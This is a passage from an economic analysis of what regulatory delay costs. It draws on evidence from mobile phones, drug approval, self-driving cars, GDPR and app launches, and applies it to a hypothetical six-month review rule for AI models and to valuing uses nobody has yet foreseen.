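His figures for mobile phones are far larger. Engineers had the technology ready in the early 1970s, but the FCC could not decide who should be allowed to run a network, and service did not begin in the United States until 1983. Scandinavia and Japan already had it by then. Hausman estimated that mobile phones were worth $49.8 billion a year to American users, with a lower bound of $24.2 billion. He put the total cost of the delay closer to $100 billion, without showing the yearly losses behind that sum. For 1983 alone he offered three estimates, in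 1994 dollars:

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and demand half as great | $16.7 billion |

Writers who cite this work use different figures, and so does Hausman. *New Products and Price Indices* says the gains exceed $25 billion a year, while his 2003 article says they exceeded $50 billion in 1994. The lower figure is safer. The estimated elasticity was only 0.51, and the surplus is infinite when a constant elasticity is below one, so he had to measure the gain from 1985 onwards instead of from the virtual price to get $49.8 billion.

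He also thought that $24.2 billion was too cautious, but his reason does not hold up. He wrote that the straight line implied a virtual price of about $97 a month, which seemed too low because some customers were already paying $125. Raising it to $125 gave $31.2 billion. But the average customer paid about $49 a month, so with an elasticity of 0.51 the straight line implies a virtual price of about $145. The $97 appears to be the gap between the average price and the virtual price, since half of $97 a month for 42 million subscribers comes to about $24 billion a year. Correcting the virtual price leaves the $24.2 billion lower bound unchanged.

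All these estimates depend on sales data that nobody had during the delay. In the early 1980s AT&T forecast about 1 million mobile subscribers for 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. An analyst who used AT&T's forecast and the same surplus per customer would have valued mobile phones at less than $0.6 billion a year.

### What the discussants disputed

Ariel Pakes, one of two economists who commented on Hausman's paper when it appeared, agreed that the losses were large enough to justify a hard look at the FCC, but he trusted the simple lower bounds more than the statistical estimates. Surplus depends on demand at prices outside the data, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the demand curve. The voice mail model left out the price of answering machines, the obvious substitute. It also implied that a 1 percent rise in income raises spending on voice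 mail by almost 5 percent, which cannot hold at every income because people would eventually spend more than they earn. Pakes was persuaded by common sense, since he found it hard to believe that the keenest user of voice mail valued it at less than $5 a month above its price.

Pakes also pointed out that Hausman's approach can value a product only after launch. An alternative is to estimate what people pay for characteristics, such as speed or capacity, and use those values to price a new combination before anyone sells it. This is difficult, but an agency writing a rule needs an estimate at that stage.

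The other discussant, Gregory Rosston, was the FCC's deputy chief economist and defended the agency on several points. He argued that prices in an earlier market could have been much more than 50 percent higher, since a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. The FCC's first plans, in 1974 and 1975, would have given each area a single mobile operator, and the delay led to two competitors instead. Withholding permission for voice mail may also have put pressure on the phone companies to open their networks. Hausman replied in a footnote that consumers were the real pawns in such a strategy. He estimated that the cross-subsidy the FCC feared would have cost less than $100,000, against a gain of more than $1 billion. Hausman was not a neutral observer either, since he had given evidence for the local phone companies in a separate dispute over their prices.

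Rosston's argument about the second operator is the most useful for judging a delay. Hausman compared the actual market with the same market arriving some years earlier. But if regulators use the time to improve the product or the market, the right comparison is with the worse version that would have come out sooner. An estimate for the review rule makes the same mistake as Hausman if it values each model with the flaws already fixed by review.

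### Drugs held back and drugs let through

Medicines provide the longest record of delay, and the only one in which researchers have regularly estimated both the benefits lost and the harm avoided. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half. He estimated the consumer surplus from the missing drugs, subtracted what patients saved by not buying useless ones, and concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases. Much of that loss came from drugs that never appeared, which need a different kind of estimate. His baseline was also open to challenge, because Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that drug research had become less productive in Britain too, although the decline was steeper in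 the United States.

Congress had acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The United States avoided most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence, and doctors abroad discovered the birth defects while she waited. An analysis that valued only the sedative's lost sales would have counted this delay only as a loss. The review rule could work the same way, since people abroad would get each new model six months earlier and problems might show up there first.

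A 1992 law allows a cleaner comparison because it changed the speed of review without changing what companies had to prove. Drug makers began paying fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. By these estimates, the gain was at least two and a half times the harm.

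The deadlines may have reduced drug safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline ran into safety problems more often than other drugs, and Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017. But Amitabh Chandra and colleagues found that a programme giving promising drugs closer attention from FDA staff cut the time spent in late-stage trials by 23 percent with no detectable loss of safety.

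This evidence suggests that a regulator can often shorten a delay by paying for more reviewers, and that setting a deadline with too few reviewers is riskier. A longer review therefore does not necessarily cost more or provide more protection.

### Self-driving cars

Regulators could assume that a drug stayed the same while they studied it, but self-driving software improves, and it may improve faster when more people use it. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the think tank RAND, describes how RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled this. They compared releasing self-driving cars when the cars were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until the cars were nearly perfect.

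| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| American lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early case, the cars improve as they are driven, becoming about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting 20 years leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran. They warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry, a risk their totals leave out. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a self-driving company and said he had no influence on the work.

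The model's main assumption was that cars need wide use to become safe. Waiting did about as well as early release only when the cars improved quickly without wide use, which the researchers thought implausible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since come close to doing this. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By the company's count, they had about 180 crashes causing injury, 82 percent fewer than the 1,020 expected of human drivers over the same distance, and about 3 causing serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected.

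Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal reports of driverless crashes with state police records, covering about 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human-driven ones. The researchers' employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), summarised the results in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, Waymo's rate per mile was 68 percent lower across four cities. Carrier Management (2026) reports reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small. IIHS also said that the federal system for monitoring these cars needs improvement.

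These results weaken one part of RAND's argument and strengthen another. Waymo made its cars safe without putting them in millions of garages, so the learning benefit of early mass release looks smaller than the model assumed. But now that the cars are this safe, each further delay means more injury crashes. On Waymo's figures, people driving themselves have about 310 more of these crashes per 100 million miles than Waymo's cars do.

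The figures apply to Waymo, not to self-driving cars in general. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Delaying that system causes no deaths. RAND's scenarios follow one average car with a known level of safety, whereas a regulator faces several systems and does not know in advance which are good. One benefit of a review is that it can help the regulator tell them apart, but RAND's researchers noted that nobody had an accepted way of doing so.

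### What users say AI is worth

Hausman's formula calculates users' gain from revenue, so it is a poor fit for products that most people use for free. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on generative AI tools in 2025. With an elasticity of 2, the formula would give a gain to users of about $3.6 billion.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each person in a representative sample of American users a sum of money to give up all AI chatbots for a month. Each sum was chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500, and the share who would accept each one gives a demand curve. In March 2026 the average user required $124.50 a month to give up chatbots, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users.

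The most recent survey, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* (July 2026), puts the total at $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier article by the two lead researchers, which estimated $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue.

Users valued the tools very unevenly. Half of the users in March 2026 would have given them up for about $11 a month. If everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published $172 billion. Most of the published total therefore comes from a minority of heavy users, including the 12 percent who refused even $500. The total may be too low because the researchers capped each person's value at $500. It may also be too high, because the question was hypothetical and people who join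 online panels probably like digital tools more than most. It excludes sellers' profits and any harm to people who don't use the tools.

The more serious problem is that the question was about losing every tool at once, whereas the review rule delays new models and leaves older ones in service. Multiplying $183 billion by half a year to get about $92 billion would therefore be badly wrong.

Changes in the survey results over time are a more promising basis for an estimate, but they are not reliable either. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average value per user rose by $26.50 a month, which adds $31 billion a year across the 99 million people who were already using the tools. If better models caused all of that increase, new releases were raising the annual value by about $47 billion each year, and being six months behind would cost about $24 billion a year. Between March and July 2026,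 however, the value per user fell slightly, and the same reasoning would imply that the delay cost nothing. Neither estimate is believable, because people also value a tool more as they learn to use it, and a few heavy users can move the average from one survey to the next.

A better survey would ask users how much they would need to be paid to use the models from six months ago for a month. Researchers could test the answers by paying some people to switch to the older models. This would measure the quantity that the review rule affects, at least for existing uses.

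### Six months of the review rule

Without the rule, the value of AI in known uses would grow from $40 billion to $48 billion a year over the first year. With the rule, users at that point have only the models that they would otherwise have had six months earlier, which are worth $44 billion a year. The difference is the cost of being half a year behind:

$8 billion × 0.5 = $4 billion a year

The loss is $3 billion in the first year, because the gap takes six months to reach its full size, and $4 billion in each later year. The total over ten years is $39 billion before discounting. The annual loss stays the same after the first year because the delayed models do arrive. If the government repealed the rule, developers could release everything that was waiting, and the loss would stop.

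A two-week review would put users 2/52 of a year behind and cost about $0.31 billion a year. The length of the review therefore matters far more than the cost of compliance, which is $0.2 billion a year:

| Length of review | Yearly loss from delay | Multiple of compliance cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $0.31 billion | 1.5 |
| 1 month | $0.67 billion | 3 |
| 3 months | $2 billion | 10 |
| 6 months | $4 billion | 20 |
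| 1 year | $8 billion | 40 |

As with drugs, extra reviewers could cost little compared with the losses from delay. The earlier breakdown allowed $6 million per release for independent reviewers, or $60 million a year. Doubling that would pay for itself if it shortened the review by three days. But if reviewers are scarce and models wait three months in a queue before a six-month review, the yearly loss rises to $6 billion.

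Most of the uncertainty is in the $8 billion, and the estimated loss is proportional to it. If new models added only $2 billion a year, a six-month delay would cost $1 billion. An analyst could estimate the yearly value by adding up the gains in the most important uses, such as coding or customer service, based on the gains from past upgrades and the share of users who adopted them quickly.

How users adopt a model also affects the loss. Suppose a bank needs a year to rebuild its software around each new model. A six-month review makes it finish six months later, so it still loses half a year of benefit, but the loss comes further in the future. A second bank upgrades every January to whatever model is available. It loses nothing if the review moves a release from March to September, but a whole year if the review moves a release from October to April. If releases are spread evenly over the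 year, its average loss is six months. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to reduce the $4 billion only if something else, such as a shortage of skilled staff, would have held the bank back until after the review anyway.

The calculation also assumes that the review postpones progress without slowing it. Developers learn from how people use their models, as self-driving firms learn from miles on the road, and the review would postpone some of that learning. If it cut the value that new models add by 5 percent, from $8 billion to $7.6 billion a year, the gap would widen every year and reach $7.8 billion after ten. A small effect on the pace of progress can eventually cost as much as the delay itself. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and Waymo's record is a reason not to assume it is large.

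The six-month delay also postpones any harm from new models, including harm that reviewers would miss. If a model makes fraud easier, the added fraud starts six months later. An analyst who values only the good uses of known products will overstate the net loss from the delay, even before counting the flaws that the review catches.

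## Estimating products that never appear

When a rule delays a product, economists can use its eventual sales to estimate what buyers lost in the meantime. A product that a rule prevents has no sales or users to study, so economists estimate the loss for a whole group of products instead. They compare how many products entered a market before and after the rule, how many survived and how many became popular. If entry falls and they know the average value of an entrant, they can estimate the value of the missing products without knowing what any of them would have been.

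The average value of a product can give a misleading estimate of the loss, though. Suppose 100 new products would enter a market without a rule, of which five would be hits worth $100 million each and the other 95 would be worth nothing. The rule makes launching more expensive, and only 50 enter. If nobody can spot the hits in advance, each has a 50 percent chance of being lost, so the expected loss is 5 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $250 million. If founders can spot them, all five go ahead, because $100 million easily covers the extra cost, and the loss is zero. Counting only entrants would show the same 50 percent fall in both cases.

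| Hits that founders can foresee | Expected loss when entry halves |
|---|---|
| None | $250 million |
| 1 | $202 million |
| 3 | $103 million |
| All 5 | $0 |

The table assumes that the foreseen hits always launch and that the rule removes 50 of the other products at random. A rule aimed at the most novel products could remove more hits than random removal would, because most of the hits may be among them.

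Two adjustments reduce the estimated loss. The $100 million should count only what a hit adds beyond the next best product, and the estimate should subtract the launch costs that developers save. If the 50 missing products would have cost $2 million each to launch, the loss falls from $250 million to $150 million. That figure is an average. By chance, the rule would remove all five hits about 3 percent of the time, and none of them another 3 percent.

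### Four million apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since May 2018, the law has applied to any firm that handles the personal data of EU residents, wherever the firm is based. It gives people rights over their data, often requires firms to get consent, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

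The economists tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. No complete list of apps existed, so they started with a partial one and followed Google's "similar apps" suggestions until they were finding only newly launched apps. They found just 44 percent of apps in the quarter of their launch, which makes the newest apps look scarcer than they are. To correct for this, they compared groups of apps at the same age, such as all those found within one quarter of launch.

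The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or about a third, between late 2017 and the end of 2018. Departures jumped from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter when the law took effect. The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, so users lost little when they went. The fall in new apps matters more:

| Apps launched after the law, compared with before | Change |
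|---|---|
| Number launched | −47.2% |
| Number reaching 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| Number reaching 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Total usage | −32.4% |
| Total usage relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

Janßen and colleagues had no data on how long people used each app, so "usage" here means the number of new user ratings.

They then built a model of how people choose apps to estimate the consumer surplus lost from the missing launches. The model includes a number for how easily one app replaces another, from 0 (every app is distinct) to 1 (apps are interchangeable), which they estimated at 0.36. In the model, removing 47.2 percent of apps at random from the 2017 store cuts consumer surplus by 32 percent. The share of surplus that remains is roughly the share of apps that remain, raised to the power of one minus the replacement number. Here that is 0.528 to the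 power 0.64, or about two-thirds.

This is a long-run figure. The full loss would occur only once every app in the store came from the smaller post-GDPR groups, which would take several years because a tenth of the apps were at least 15 quarters old.

Surplus falls from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter in the model, but Janßen and colleagues say they do not rely heavily on the dollar amounts, because only 6 percent of apps charge a download price and the data therefore provide little evidence of how users respond to prices. They still use the dollar amounts to compare the loss with the gain in privacy. The loss comes to $28.74 per user per year, while the reduction in requests for sensitive data is worth between $1.13 and $11.25. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it depends on dollar amounts they treat with caution and leaves out other protections, such as better security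 and the right to have data erased.

Whether the old market had too many apps also depends on the dollar value. A new app often takes users from existing ones, so developers can spend more on launches than users gain from them. Janßen and colleagues calculate that too many apps entered the market before the law if the true surplus was less than 28 percent of their estimate. Losing some apps would then have been beneficial.

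### What else happened in 2018

Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at Oxford, doubted in *Response* that the law had caused the fall, because the study had no control group and Google was clearing out its store at the same time. Google had begun to remove apps without privacy policies, and its automated review was getting better at catching clones of popular apps. Apple's store, which had always removed abandoned apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law and had already lost 8 percent before it. Kollnig and Binns later reissued the reply as *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022).

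Their strongest evidence comes from a single day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the law applied, when 116,654 apps disappeared from Google's store. Another half a million had disappeared by the end of April. Thousands of developers are unlikely to have chosen the same day to quit, but Google could have removed that many apps at once.

Much of the evidence that Janßen and colleagues offer for their explanation fits a purge by Google equally well. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave in the first quarter, and the apps that left had received fewer updates. Either a law that raised the cost of using data or a purge of neglected apps with poor privacy practices would produce both patterns. About 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared within a year, compared with 38 to 50 percent for developers in six countries outside the EU, including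 India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues took this as a sign that the law had affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same result.

Kollnig and Binns overstate their case in places too. They say that Google removed apps that did not meet a new technical standard, but the headline of a news report they cite describes a requirement for new and updated apps, which would not have affected dormant ones. They also say less about new apps. Launches fell by about half on Apple's store as well, which Google's removals cannot explain.

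The fall in launches is therefore more credible as an effect of the law than the rise in departures, but its size is doubtful. Launches were already falling before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, which is plausible, but launches would also have fallen if developers were running out of ideas. Launches on Google's store also kept falling, from about 100,000 a quarter after the law to about 60,000 in 2020. A single increase in costs should reduce launches once, so something else was probably reducing them too, unless developers were becoming more worried about fines.

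A survey of 650 German app developers gives more direct evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, and it counted developers instead of apps, so it cannot measure the percentage fall in launches.

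A later study used countries outside the EU as controls. *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* covers the 30 most popular free apps on Apple's store in each of 155 countries, over 26 months from 2017 to 2019. If the law had kept future hits out of the market, established apps should have stayed at the top for longer. In EU countries, the average age of the top apps did not clearly change, the average size of their publishers did not change much, and the share of newcomers to the charts rose.

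The main change was in where popular apps came from. According to W. P. Carey School's *Foreign apps gain after privacy regulations raise consumer comfort* (2025), the average number of EU apps in a top-30 list fell from 9.42 to 7.74, while the number from elsewhere rose from 18.52 to 20.47. The researchers think the law reassured Europeans about foreign apps.

This makes a collapse in major hits less likely, but it doesn't rule out a loss of surplus. A top-30 chart always lists 30 apps, so when a hit goes missing, the next app takes its place. An app can also be new to the chart without being new to the store. And thousands of moderately popular apps, with around 100,000 installations each, could vanish without affecting the top 30.

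### How much developers can foresee

Whether the law reduced users' surplus by a third or by much less depends heavily on how well developers could predict which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues tested this by comparing the fall in launches with the fall in usage. If developers could tell which apps would fail, the law would mostly have discouraged those, and usage would have fallen by much less than launches. But launches fell by 47.2 percent and usage by 45.3 percent, which suggests that developers had almost no idea which apps would succeed.

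However, the 45.3 percent figure is measured per Android user, and the number of users was growing quickly. Total usage of the newer apps fell by 32.4 percent. Using the per-user figure means assuming that people who bought their first Android phone in 2018 would have wanted new apps as much as earlier buyers did. The number of apps reaching 100,000 installations also fell by less than the number of launches, which suggests that developers could partly predict which apps would succeed.

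Janßen and colleagues therefore ran the model again with developers who had a little foresight about app quality. A correlation of only 0.12 between predicted and actual quality (1 would be perfect foresight) was enough to explain the smaller fall in successful apps. With that much foresight, the loss of surplus is 17.5 percent instead of 32 percent. But total usage falls by only about 17 percent in this version, much less than either measured fall.

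| Change to the main estimate | Loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Developers have slight foresight | 17.5% |
| The law removes a third of apps instead of 47.2% | About 20% |
| Apps replace each other more easily (0.75 instead of 0.36) | About 13% |

Each row changes only one assumption, and none allows for the law having caused only part of the fall in launches. If it caused half, the rough formula above gives a loss of about 16 percent even with no foresight. The abstract's "about a third" is therefore close to the top of the plausible range. The bottom of the range is still a substantial loss for a market with billions of users, provided the law caused much of the fall.

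### Investors and patents

Counting investments instead of products gives an earlier warning, because investors commit money years before a product would appear. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that EU start-ups received fewer deals a month in GDPR's first year than start-ups in the United States and elsewhere, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*. An article published by Competition Policy International reports a relative fall of 22.2 percent in the number of venture deals between EU technology firms and foreign investors.

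A newer study by Jin and Wagman with two other economists, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), uses a stricter comparison. It sets industries that rely heavily on data against industries that do not, in Europe and in the United States, before and after the law. This accounts for a general slowdown in Europe, which would have hurt both kinds of European industry, and for a worldwide loss of interest in data businesses, which would have hurt American ones too. With both effects subtracted, funding rounds that included American investors and no European ones fell 19.2 percent in Europe's data-heavy industries.

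This is better evidence of cause than the app study, but it measures something narrower. The count would also fall if an American fund brought in a European partner instead of investing alone, even though the start-up still got its money. If some funds moved their money from Europe to the United States, the gap between the two markets would widen by more than Europe lost, and the world would have lost even less. A missing deal, like a missing app, may also represent little lost benefit, since most start-ups fail and investors may have dropped the weakest ones.

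*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses a cleaner comparison from French labour law, which imposes many extra duties on firms once they have 50 employees. The share of firms that patent drops just below that size, as if firms avoided growing past the threshold. They estimate that the duties reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5 percent. The duties mainly reduced incremental inventions and affected radical ones much less. If the same held for an AI rule, an analyst who valued each missing invention at the average for all inventions would overstate the loss.

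Researchers can compare firms just below and just above a size threshold, because firms with 45 and 55 employees are otherwise much alike. Several AI laws also have thresholds, based on revenue or on the computing power used to train a model. Only a handful of developers of the largest models are near any of these thresholds, so researchers could not use the French method on them. It might work for the thousands of firms near a revenue threshold like California's.

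### From European apps to American state laws

Joshua Levine, of the Foundation for American Innovation, uses some of this evidence to argue for regulatory restraint in the United States. In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a Cato Institute paper, he defines the long-run cost of regulation as the products and innovations that never appear because of it. He worries most about rules on AI models, because one model can serve every industry and a rule on models therefore affects more uses than a rule on any single product.

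The reasoning is sound, but the paper does not estimate the loss from any state law. It cites the app study once, to support the claim that the GDPR has hurt start-ups while helping large incumbents. The study found fewer new apps but did not test whether large publishers gained. Janßen and colleagues cite other research that found the market for web technology became more concentrated after the law. The later study found no such change in the top app charts.

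Levine's comparisons between Europe and the United States are weaker. He notes that the seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and that American start-ups raised 165 percent more venture capital in 2023. He calls European regulation "a key culprit". But Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already far ahead of any European rival when the GDPR took effect, and the two economies also differ in their capital markets, languages and defence spending. The comparisons therefore don't show how much of the gap any rule caused. He also quotes forecasts that AI will add 2 to 10 percent to world GDP, which could lead readers to mistakenly count all of AI's benefits as lost to one rule.

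His count of state bills also needs care. Legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, but fewer than 100 became law, and many of those set up studies or banned certain deepfakes. He names only Colorado and Utah as having passed the kind of law he fears most, and he praises Utah's for clarifying existing law and offering companies relief from some rules.

His argument about the cost of many different rules is stronger. Suppose an AI product would earn $10 million in profit across the country, and complying with one state's rule costs $300,000. A single national rule with the same compliance cost would not stop the launch. But if all fifty states wrote their own rules, complying with all of them would cost $15 million. The developer would then sell only in states with at least 3 percent of its customers, roughly the ten largest, and people in the other states would not get the product.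 If each state analyzed only its own rule, none of the fifty analyses would show this loss.

State laws could also provide the control group that the app study lacked. A researcher could compare the number of AI hiring tools on sale in Colorado with the number in similar states, before and after Colorado's law takes effect. But if developers applied the strictest state's rules everywhere, as Levine expects them to do with California's, the comparison would show no difference between states even if every state had lost products.

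### Rules that lead to inventions

In a 1995 article, Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that environmental rules, if well designed, can lead to inventions that more than cover the full cost of complying. The usual objection, which Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney made the same year, is that a firm would already have made any invention that paid for itself. Porter and van der Linde had anticipated this objection, arguing that managers have limited attention and often overlook waste until a rule makes them measure it.

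The evidence supports the weaker version of their claim better than the stronger one. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that American industries that spent more on complying with environmental rules later spent more on research, but they found little sign that this led to more patents. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules can lead to cleaner technologies and generally have small effects on competitiveness. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites both the 1995 article and this review to argue that AI rules need not slow innovation.

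Evidence that an effect is small does not show that it is positive. Extra research on compliance also displaces other work, so an analyst should count the value of a better safety test to users and subtract the value of the work it displaced. Few studies measure the value of the displaced work. Most of the evidence also concerns pollution, where a regulator can measure emissions.

The design of a rule affects which inventions it encourages. David Popp found that when American law required new power stations to install sulphur scrubbers, patented inventions mostly made the scrubbers cheaper to run. After the 1990 law put a price on each ton of emissions, new inventions also made scrubbers remove more sulphur. The review rule resembles the older law. A developer that invents a test that finds dangerous flaws in a week still has to wait six months, so it has little reason to develop one. If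 developers could release a model as soon as it passed, they would have a strong incentive to make testing faster.

The privacy law made new apps less likely to ask for sensitive data, though perhaps not by much. About 50 percent asked for at least one kind before the law, compared with about 44 percent afterwards. The share was already falling, and when Janßen and colleagues accounted for that trend, their estimate of the law's effect shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3.

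### Trust

Rules can also create products by making customers more willing to buy them. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that the EU's AI Act will give firms legal certainty and consumers a reason to trust AI. Their best example is aviation. In 1959, the chance of a fatal airline accident in the United States or Canada was 1 in 25,000 per departure. It is now about 1 in 29 million in the United States or EU. Few people would fly today at the old risk. But engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and the example doesn't show how much of the added safety came from regulation.

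Abiri goes further and says that investment flows towards regulated markets. The venture studies found the opposite for the GDPR, at least for American investors and data-heavy European firms. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, though both also received generous public subsidies.

The study of Apple's top charts has the best measured evidence that the law affected demand through trust. If Europeans chose more foreign apps because the law reassured them, the effect should be larger where people worry more about privacy. It was larger for free apps than for paid ones, which tend to collect less data, and in app categories that require more data. It was also largest in the EU countries where people are most sensitive about privacy. No one surveyed the users about their reasons, but an explanation based on compliance costs would not predict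 this pattern.

These users switched from one app to another, and the charts cannot show whether they used more apps in total, which an estimate of forgone benefits would require. If a British hospital buys a reviewed AI system instead of an unreviewed one, the review changes which firm gets the money, and the gain is only the difference in quality. If the hospital would otherwise have bought nothing, the system's whole value counts as a benefit of the rule. A survey of buyers who have held back could distinguish these cases, as long as it asked what they would buy under the rule and not just whether they would like a rule.

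Under the review rule, if reviews made cautious users confident enough to raise the value of AI in known uses by 5 percent, the gain on a starting value of $40 billion a year would be $2 billion a year at first. That is half of the $4 billion that users lose to delay, and the gain would grow as AI became more valuable. Nobody has evidence for 5 percent, or for the zero that an analyst implicitly assumes by leaving trust out.

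### Models missing under the review rule

The delay estimate assumed that all ten models a year still appear, but the $20 million cost of a review might stop some of them. Ten is too few to measure the loss by counting releases, as Janßen and colleagues did with apps, because a fall from ten to eight could easily be chance. An analyst would instead have to estimate which developers are likely to give up and what their models would have added.

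If two of the ten disappear and each would have added an average amount, the value that new models add falls from $8 billion to $6.4 billion a year. The shortfall then grows every year, unlike the loss from delay, because nobody ever releases the missing models. After ten years it would reach about $15 billion a year. However, a $20 million bill matters most to small developers, and their models may be ones that few people would have used. Rivals may also fill the gap:

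| What goes missing each year | Yearly loss after ten years, on top of delay |
|---|---|
| Two little-used models, with 1% of the value between them | $0.8 billion |
| Two average models, but rivals match them within a year | $1.6 billion |
| Two average models that nobody ever matches | $15 billion |

The middle row is probably closest to how the AI industry works now, since competing developers often reach similar abilities within months of each other. Justifying a larger figure would require evidence that small developers sometimes produce advances that larger ones would have missed for years. If they do, the small developers and their investors may not know it in advance, and those who give up would include some with the best ideas.

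An exemption for small developers would keep most of these models on the market, and it would do little to undermine the rule's purpose if small developers' models are less dangerous. It would also create a threshold, and the French evidence suggests that some firms would deliberately stay below it.

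## Valuing capabilities whose uses are not yet known

The $8 billion a year in the review rule example is the value of uses that people can already name. A general-purpose model may also have uses that nobody had described when the agency wrote its analysis. If the agency leaves them out, it values them at zero, with no more evidence for that figure than for any other.

### Three kinds of ignorance

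Sometimes an analyst knows what a product is for but not how much people will use it. AT&T's forecast of 1 million mobile phone subscribers was too low by a factor of more than 40, but nobody doubted that people would use the phones to make calls. An analyst may also know what kind of product is coming but not which one. Nobody can name next year's most popular app, though researchers can count how many apps launch and how few succeed. In other cases, nobody has thought of the use, so the analysis omits it.

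| What the analyst does not know | Example | What the analyst can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a known use | How many people will pay for AI transcription | Give a range, based on surveys or similar products |
| Which product of a familiar kind will succeed | Next year's popular apps | Use the average for past launches |
| That the use exists | Broadcasting, to the inventor of radio | Borrow from other technologies, or test the rule under several assumptions |

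*Uncertainty and Technological Change*, by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, collects cases in which people failed to see what a new technology was for. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between two points that wires could not connect, such as a ship and the shore. When broadcasting was still a proposal, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to telephones. In 1988 the first transatlantic cable to use optical fibre, which depended on lasers, carried 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 on the best cable of 1966. Rosenberg prefers the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty" for such cases because the people making decisions had no useful probabilities to work with.

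Some of Rosenberg's other cases are failed forecasts about uses that people had already described. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers in 1949, when a computer could fill a huge room and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes. Rosenberg thinks Watson may have been right about the computers of that time. Both mistakes were mainly about how fast a technology would improve. In an AI analysis, that question belongs in the baseline, where an analyst can at least draw on past rates of progress.

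### Why an expected value fails

To calculate an expected value, an analyst lists every possible outcome, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds the results. In the running example, developers release ten models each year. If one of them has a 50 percent chance of adding $500 million to annual value, a 30 percent chance of adding $1 billion and a 20 percent chance of adding $1.25 billion, its expected value is $800 million.

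The method works only if the list of uses is complete. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that some customer will find a use worth $20 billion a year. That possibility has an expected value of $1 billion a year, more than everything on the list combined, and the analyst cannot tell that it is missing.

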